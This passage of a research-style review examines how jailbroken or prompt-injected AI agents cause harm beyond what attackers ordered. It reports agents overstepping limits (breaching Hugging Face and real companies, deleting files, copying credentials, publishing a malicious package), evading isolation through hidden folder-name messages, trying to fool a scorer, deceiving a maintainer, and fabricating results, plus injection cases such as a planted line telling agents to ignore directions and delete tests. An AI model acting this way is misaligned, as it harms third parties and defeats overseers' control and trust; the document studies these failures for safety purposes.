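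The same case shows that an attacker who plants text can sometimes correct the agent. The first version of the paper says that Ash "readily complied" with the holidays, but according to the web edition, it refused about half the time. Negev then reworded the document, sometimes using what Ash had said when refusing, until Ash complied. An attacker who can edit a live document and watch the results has much of a jailbreaker's control, but the attacker behind the invoice could do neither.

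Earlier, in 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a laboratory worm that spread between AI email assistants by getting them to copy the planted text into their messages. In that attack, as in the email attack NIST described, the attacker ordered the spread. The constitution contained no order to share it, but it still reached Jarvis.

Ash refused when another researcher, Sam, asked it to post a fake system notice that would tell other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning of data loss. It decoded the hidden part of the notice and recognised it as an attempt to steal data. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues count more than 14 variants of injection that Ash rejected. But Ash volunteered a link to a message that looked like a set of community rules. A filter that looks for obviously malicious text would probably have missed that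 link too.

Agents can also pass on warnings. Two others in the study, Doug and Mira, separately received a request from Shapira to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. Nobody had told them to discuss it, but after reading Mira's summary of its day, Doug warned that the request was part of a pattern of social engineering, and the two agreed to be more careful.

### Recruiting an agent with more powerful tools

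An injected agent that lacks the tools to carry out the planted instruction may be able to call on another agent that has them. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI system. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests.

Costello set up an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to create a ticket with an instruction planted in the description. An administrator then asked an agent, whose normal job was to read and categorise tickets, to handle this one. The agent read the instruction and, with help from a second agent that could read and change records, copied the contents of a ticket the attacker could not read into the attacker's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.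 In other tests, Costello got agents to send records out by email and to give an attacker's account administrator rights.

The second agent had more powerful tools but no higher privileges than the first. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the task. Here the administrator started it, so the first agent already had administrator privileges when it read the attacker's text.

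Costello's text explicitly allowed the agent to look for others if it couldn't finish alone. The attacker therefore designed the spread, at least in outline, and the leak was harm the attacker ordered. ServiceNow's software, rather than the text, selected which agent to recruit, using a component called the Orchestrator that searches the team for the most suitable one. By default, the software puts agents deployed to the same channel on one team and lets them find one another.

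The platform might have brought in a second agent even if the attacker had not permitted it, because it normally passes unfinished work to other agents. Costello does not report a test with that permission removed. Such a test would show how much of the spread came from the attacker and how much from the platform. If the agents still cooperated in that test, the attacker would have ordered the theft but not the recruitment.

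TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* illustrates the finding with a different example. A malformed customer request leads a "triage" agent to ask for a full export of a case, and a second agent compiles the data and sends it outside the company. The first agent seems to come up with the export request on its own. This example does not appear in Costello's article, and it makes the agents look more inventive than the tests showed.

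ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello also blames configuration, which is relevant to the deployer's duty to limit permissions. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since in November 2025 it announced a product for detecting and blocking such attacks on ServiceNow agents (AppOmni, 2025).

### Coding agents outside the laboratory

Coding agents are obvious targets because they read other people's files and can run commands on a developer's machine. In July 2025, someone planted an instruction in a release of Amazon's Q coding assistant that told it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant did less than it was told only because the attacker made a syntax error that, according to Amazon, stopped the attack from running.

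The maintainers of jqwik, a software testing tool, hid a line in its output that told AI agents to ignore their earlier directions and delete all jqwik tests. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes this as part of a backlash by software projects against AI coding assistants. It is unclear whether any agent obeyed. If one did, the lost tests would be directed harm, and any other files it deleted to get the project running again would be excess.

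SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes a larger experiment that reached working systems. Tenet Threat Labs planted instructions in false reports to Sentry, a service developers use to track faults in their software. Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed to the attack, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code.

SC Media does not describe what else those assistants did. Each false report described a fault that did not exist, so even without the test code it could have led an assistant to try to repair working software. Tenet had not ordered such repairs, and a count of the machines that ran the test code would not show them.

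None of these accounts documents an injected coding agent causing damage beyond what the planted text called for. This is weak evidence that such damage doesn't happen, because researchers who plant test code mainly want to know whether it runs. A developer who finds files missing may also never connect the loss to text the agent read earlier.

### What the benchmarks count

Controlled tests could answer the question better, but most tests of prompt injection record whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and, often, whether it also finished the user's task. They mostly don't measure excess harm. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, reports how often agents complete their users' tasks, with and without an attack, and how often they carry out the injected instructions. If the accounts agent sent the customer list, processed the invoice and deleted the backups, such a test would record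 a successful attack and a completed task, but it would miss the deletion unless someone had written a check for it.

Shapira and colleagues describe several broader benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step tasks from their own user and measures whether they refuse and how well they resist jailbreaks. OS-Harm tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. The misbehaviour category is useful, but harm the attacker did not order belongs partly to it and partly to prompt injection, because the agent misbehaves while under attack.

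OpenAgentSafety comes closer to measuring excess harm. It gives agents real tools in an isolated environment and sets more than 350 tasks, some with harmless requests and some with hostile ones. Fixed rules check the final state of the system, and a language model judges the agent's steps, including unsafe actions it tried but failed to complete. These checks could reveal a deletion the attacker didn't order. But labeling an action unsafe doesn't show whether the attacker ordered it, and the language model's judgments are not always reliable in subtle cases.

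Harm that appears later is even harder to catch. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks whose effects build up across sessions. In one of Chu's examples, a planted document corrupts an agent's memory and changes what it does in an unrelated task weeks later. If the accounts agent exported the customer list every month, a test that ended with the first export would record only one leak. Chu classified the papers alone and left out most conference talks and company reports, so the survey may have missed some tests.

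A benchmark could measure excess harm by running each task with and without the planted text and recording every change the agent made. The designers would then set aside the changes that the user or the attacker had asked for. Any remaining damage that appeared only in the attacked runs would be excess harm that the injection had probably caused. The clean runs matter because agents also do unrequested things when nobody is attacking them. Each task would need many runs of both kinds, since the same agent can act differently each time.

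Investigators of real attacks cannot rerun the event, and the records they need are often held by different parties. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim can see what an agent did and the company hosting the model can see the model calls behind it, but neither can see both. The planted text may also be missing, because an attacker who controls the page can change or remove it after the agent has read it.

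## Why do agents overstep, and how often when nobody is attacking them?

Real incidents have provided something close to the clean runs that such a benchmark would need. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. No attacker had subverted them, and their testers had meant them to attack only practice targets. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". If agents overreach even without an attacker, a jailbreak or prompt injection may produce excess harm just by directing that existing tendency toward a worse purpose.

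### Goals that leave the means open

People who ask for a result rarely list every step they would object to. Suppose a clerk tells the accounts agent to clear the week's post by five o'clock, and none of the invoices contains hidden text. If the drive fills up, deleting the backups would help the agent finish on time. Whether it deletes them depends on how it treats actions that the clerk didn't mention.

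OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on a family of models, describes agents that assume an action is allowed unless it is explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some work might be lost. In another case, a job that Sol had to keep running could not read its files, so Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

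Training may encourage agents to overstep. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only whether the task got done, an attempt that broke a rule on the way still gets full marks, so the model can learn to take such shortcuts.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI suspects that Sol oversteps partly because it is more persistent, and has seen stronger effects when the prompt stresses persistence. Anthropic searched its training runs for the origin of a related fault, in which Claude explains away evidence that it should stop. It found examples, but they did not become more common during training, and it could not identify a single root cause.

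### An impossible task at OpenAI

Clear instructions don't always prevent overreach. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents are told to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The instructions allowed no other method, but the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

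In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for workarounds and explored an internal software store that all the agents shared. They discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

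OpenAI used no such scorer, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. But the agents set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

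Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, although Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another conceded that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the transcripts, in which most agents were looking for information about the scorer.

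A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

The breach suggests that an attacker's orders may not restrain an agent any better than OpenAI's did. An agent told by a thief to copy one database and touch nothing else could still damage others if the permitted method fails. But the agents in the breach were unusual. About 95% were instances of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of a public model for which OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking.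 The agents could also get stolen credentials, working exploits and encouragement from hundreds of others, which an accounts agent working alone could not.

### Claude and the real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the review had missed, and a much wider search then found nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden flag. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access, and the prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

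Three of the incidents began when Claude got stuck. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its fictional target, found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it in all four runs of the exercise. An internal research model lost its target when the test shut down the target machine after 24 hours, so it scanned for other machines and broke into systems belonging to strangers. SC Media reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its target by assigning it a duplicate network address. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, failed, and then attacked a third party's machine.

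Letting the model give up made a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. When the replay started at the point where the model found that its target was gone, it quit every time within four turns. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Agents may therefore sometimes persist because they have no acceptable way to stop. The accounts agent might have reported that the drive was full if its instructions had allowed it to leave the job unfinished.

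In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

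Mythos 5 wrote throughout the run that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to be what the model believed, then tested that reading by showing the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but its earlier conclusions seem to have affected how it interpreted each new result.

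Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Long runs make this worse. Each of these runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention. When Anthropic replayed part of a run and inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own work followed. This suggests that a rule stated once at the start of a long job may have little effect by the end. However, the replays began partway through a run that had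 already gone wrong, so they may exaggerate how readily the model would overstep from a fresh start.

These exercises resemble a common kind of jailbreak. In most of the recorded attacks, the attacker got past the agent's refusals by claiming to be running an authorised test. Anthropic's testers told Claude much the same thing, though in their case it was true. In both situations, the agent starts out believing that its hacking is legitimate and may interpret later warning signs in that light. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but jailbreakers often give that instruction.

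### When testers left the internet open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident without a misconfigured network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

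Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35, taking two. The other five models did not overstep in 44 runs. The number of runs is a better guide to how often models overstep than the number of actions, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

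In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so that belief cannot fully explain the overstepping. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not previously been clear that trained models needed that instruction. AISI remains unsure to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario.

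### Lost files in ordinary work

Agents doing ordinary work with their usual safeguards in place are a better comparison for an agent that receives a planted instruction during a routine task. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could complete coding tasks without overwriting a user's own changes. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88. If those scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote the user's changes in about 17 tasks out of 100, up from 12 for GPT-5.5. On a stricter measure that also required a correct result, both models scored 0.44.

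Part of the difference may come from the prompts. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. But Sol also did worse in a second comparison, in which OpenAI had both models continue from the same points in records of its staff's coding sessions. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rate of such actions as low.

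Users reported similar losses after the model's release. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how the investor Matt Shumer gave the agent full access to a Mac and lost almost all the files on it. A screenshot from another case showed the agent reporting that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared a database's tables. Running the tests was a mistake, whereas choosing three substitute machines to delete was a decision, but a user who has lost data may not be able to tell which kind of error caused the loss.

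Sol also made false reports. It wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this had not happened. Criminals have also received fabricated results from their agents, and Sol's draft suggests that agents can fabricate results without being jailbroken.

### Rates that depend on the test

The incidents attract attention because they were serious, but they are a poor guide to how often agents overstep. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It includes only known cases, so readers can't tell from it how many sessions passed without trouble.

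AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* comes closer to giving a rate. AISI used a language model to check transcripts of hacking tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. All five models tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, the rates were 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model may miss cases. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

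Anthropic measured a higher rate for Mythos 5 when it simulated the conditions of that model's incident. In an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

| Setting | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenge with open internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
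| Standard hacking tests | An attempt to go out of scope or break a rule | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, across five models |
| Coding tasks that risked overwriting a user's changes | Score for avoiding overwrites (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.83; GPT-5.5: 0.88 |
| Simulated exercise with no permitted solution | A severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

These figures measure different things. Cheating can be as minor as looking up an answer online, which harms nobody, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents do damage. The last row comes from a test designed to tempt the model, so it is weak evidence of how often such situations arise.

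A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI had found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because supply-chain attacks are only one kind of violation.

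Good test results before release can also mislead. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then rated Mythos 5 only slightly behind Mythos Preview in overall conduct, but noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack.

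### Failed containment or misaligned conduct?

Anthropic initially described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because someone had left internet access open, the prompt had told Claude it had no access, and breaking into computers was the assigned task. Claude pursued no goal of its own. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

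Anthropic withdrew the rest of that explanation in September 2026, after the replays. Mythos 5 had discounted evidence that it could recognise well in other circumstances. Opus 4.7 had understood that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped once it recognised a real company. In replays from that point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

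OpenAI's case fits the containment explanation less well, because the agents broke through the containment themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". At AISI, the testers had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it had no barrier to break, and it still deceived a stranger.

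The two explanations are compatible. Weak containment explains how the agents were able to reach real victims, but not why they treated those victims as acceptable targets, or why some continued after recognising that they had left the task they were given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the event to both a failure of operational security and the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm.

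The missing filters also matter when applying these results to subverted agents. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the breach. An attacker using a public model would have to get past such filters as well as the model's trained refusals. But the models in Anthropic's incidents had kept their safety training, so a jailbreak of that training cannot have made them overstep.

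Mythos 5 targeted real people or organisations in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, with no criminal involved. This makes it harder to blame an attack for everything a subverted agent does. If a criminal jailbroke the same model and it attacked someone the criminal had never mentioned, the jailbreak might have given it the opportunity without otherwise influencing that choice.

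## Does a jailbreak unlock one request or change the agent's conduct generally?

How much an attack influences an agent's later choices depends on what the attack changes in the agent. Suppose a clerk wants to take the firm's customer records to a rival. The clerk claims to be running an authorised security test, and this persuades the accounts agent to copy the records. Three hypotheses about how the lie affected the agent predict different later behaviour.

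On the *lost-refusal* hypothesis, the clerk has removed the agent's objection to this request and left the rest of its restraint intact. On the *false-belief* hypothesis, the agent believes it is in a test and will do anything a real test would justify. On the *bad-character* hypothesis, the clerk has pushed the model out of its usual role as a helpful, law-abiding assistant and into the role of someone who does harm generally.

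| What the agent meets next | Lost refusal | False belief | Bad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's password, which a security tester might try | Leaves it alone | Tries it | Tries it |
| A chance to hide its own mistake in the accounts | Reports the mistake | Reports the mistake | May hide it |
| Proof that nobody authorised a test | Keeps copying the records | Stops | Keeps going |

These predictions are about the jailbreak's added effect, since some models would try the password without an attacker. Different jailbreaks may work in different ways, so more than one hypothesis can be true.

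### Models that cannot refuse

If refusing is separate from the rest of a model's conduct, a model without refusals should behave normally until someone asks it for something harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By that measure, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas, so it was not broadly malicious. But in one of those areas, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user without being asked.

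Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusals from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by changing their weights in three ways. All three brought compliance with harmful requests close to the maximum. A model rewarded for complying with one category of harmful request usually complied with the others too, although someone still had to make the requests. Its responses averaged about 4.6 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

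The models trained by reward could still recognise harm. They rated the requests they had just obeyed as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Instructing them to reflect on safety before answering lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and to 2.7 for Llama. Models that had learned by imitating harmful answers lost much of this judgement. The reward-trained models also began, though nobody had requested it, to claim they had completed actions they could not perform.

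Removing refusals can affect decisions that have nothing to do with harm. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with "uncensored" versions, in which the internal signal associated with refusing had been suppressed. The models predicted whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task neither original ever refused. Over 21,600 decisions, the uncensored versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both models' confidence in their predictions also changed. The result doesn't show that the models became malicious, but it counts against a strict version of the lost-refusal hypothesis.

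All of this is indirect evidence about the clerk's case, because the clerk changed only the text the agent was reading. Changes to a model's weights persist, and they may have side effects that a prompt does not.

### When the false belief is corrected

Most of the recorded attackers, like the clerk, claimed to have authorisation. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that open models that refuse overtly hostile instructions sabotaged decoy systems in up to 99% of decisions when told the task was authorised testing. *Rouxii* doesn't establish whether the models believed this or simply treated it as permission.

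There is some evidence that a model's view of the harm matters. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models that, after training on harmless material such as mathematics, reasoned themselves into complying with harmful requests. In one such model, an internal measure of how harmful the request seemed to it fell as it reasoned towards compliance. That model came up with its own excuse, whereas an attacker who claims to be authorised gives the model one.

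The false-belief hypothesis makes a sharper prediction, that the agent will stop when it learns the truth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a follow-up to the incident at AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a hacking exercise. The model had described the project's maintainer, a real person, as simulated.

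Järviniemi and colleagues returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code, when it was relying on a written summary of its earlier work. They edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue with simulated tools. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

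Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

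Mythos 5 also made poor inferences that favoured continuing its task. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for Claude in the project that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model's pursuit of its task partly produced the false belief, and correcting that belief removed an excuse for the behaviour but not its cause. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern in another AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). It sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was simulated, but it also frequently attacked when it was unsure whether this was true.

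No attacker deceived these models, and their testers had asked them to hack something. The results still suggest that the accounts agent might continue even if someone told it the truth halfway through the clerk's "test".

### Bad code and bad character

The bad-character hypothesis draws on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for simple code with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

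The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the model rated its own alignment 40 out of 100 when asked.

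In a talk, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a comparison model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Evans explains in *Emergent Misalignment* that this model showed almost no misalignment, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Misalignment seems to depend on the assistant in the training examples harming an unsuspecting user.

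To compare emergent misalignment with jailbreaking, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight main questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, mostly refused harmful requests but volunteered malicious opinions and advice. Evans concludes that emergent misalignment and jailbreaking are different.

This is the best-known evidence that a jailbreak does not make a model misaligned, but it is weaker than it appears. On a second set of questions, which Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the insecure-code model and the jailbroken model gave misaligned answers at nearly the same rate, 5.7% and 5.2%. The jailbroken model had also learned to comply through training, rather than being persuaded by a user.

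### A character inside the model

The leading explanation for the spread is that models learn to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text they first train on. Training on code with hidden security flaws makes them more likely to imitate villains, because villains are the sort of characters who would write such code. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, add that becoming generally misaligned is more stable and fits the training examples better than learning to misbehave in one area.

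Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models they had fine-tuned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening just one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

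The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, and less to other kinds. The bad-character hypothesis is therefore more plausible when an attacker assigns the agent a criminal persona than when the clerk's story casts it as a respectable security tester. Even for persona jailbreaks, an active feature doesn't prove that an agent will go on to do harm nobody asked for.

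It is also unclear whether a single bad character explains all the results. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the internal changes that different kinds of bad training produced in the open model Olmo. The changes from bad medical advice were similar to those from bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction) but almost unrelated to those from insecure code (−0.04).

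### How well the effect replicates

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Wang and colleagues got a stronger effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects than from insecure code. They could largely reverse it with about 120 examples of good code. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes a failed attempt to reproduce it in a Qwen coding model, which wrote code instead of giving malicious answers.

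Some of the measured effect may come from how researchers train and score the models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment appeared but was sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and an apparently rapid cure depended largely on the length of the answers. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, reports that training on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers count as misaligned, a rate comparable to that from some deliberately malicious training sets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so a single rate can hide what has changed.

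Tests can miss the effect as well as exaggerate it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can make a model pass the usual tests even though it still misbehaves in particular contexts.

Most of these studies score answers to questions, which may not predict what an agent does with tools. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on examples of harmful tool use and then placed it in simulated workplaces. The model leaked confidential information, a harm not in the training examples, in about 24% of runs, up from 4.6%. But blackmail stayed below 3%, and tests found no scheming.

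Anthropic has also reported wider misconduct in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, partly replicated this, though a commenter pointed out that the rates of misconduct were low on every test except one that involved framing a colleague.

### The same effect from a prompt

A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so it matters whether text in the prompt can have the same effect as training. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when they showed GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code in its prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave newer models prompts containing 16 examples of bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about something unrelated.

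Afonin and colleagues found that examples placed in the prompt led some models from all four families they tested to give misaligned answers, at rates of up to 24% across the experiments. Such answers almost never appeared without the examples. In Gemini 3 Pro, the 24% rate came from examples containing false statements that were not themselves harmful, such as common myths. Telling that model to put safety first cut the rate to about 1%, and telling it to put the context first raised it to 41%. The researchers infer that the examples create a conflict between two trained habits, staying safe and following the pattern in the prompt. If so, the model has not really acquired a new character, and a reminder can restore its usual behavior.

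How the text is presented to the model also matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same bad advice either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. The examples produced about 30 percentage points more misaligned answers, and the documents produced fewer than 1%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and several other models showed none.

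This is mildly reassuring about prompt injection, because a poisoned invoice normally reaches the agent as a document. It is less reassuring about a long jailbroken session, in which the agent's own harmful actions build up in its context. But when Liu and colleagues showed the model a log of harmful answers without asking it to continue in the same way, only 3.9% of its replies were misaligned.

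The work an agent does may also return it to its normal behavior. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models moved from their default assistant character during conversations. The models moved away from it in response to emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature, but stayed close to it during coding and other well-defined tasks, which take up most of an agent's time.

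### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have jailbroken agents for one task and then scored them on harms that nobody requested. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) comes closest. In its simulation, manipulated agents arrived at a lethal step before anyone had asked for it, but the attackers had designed the manipulation to lead to that step, so they intended the harm.

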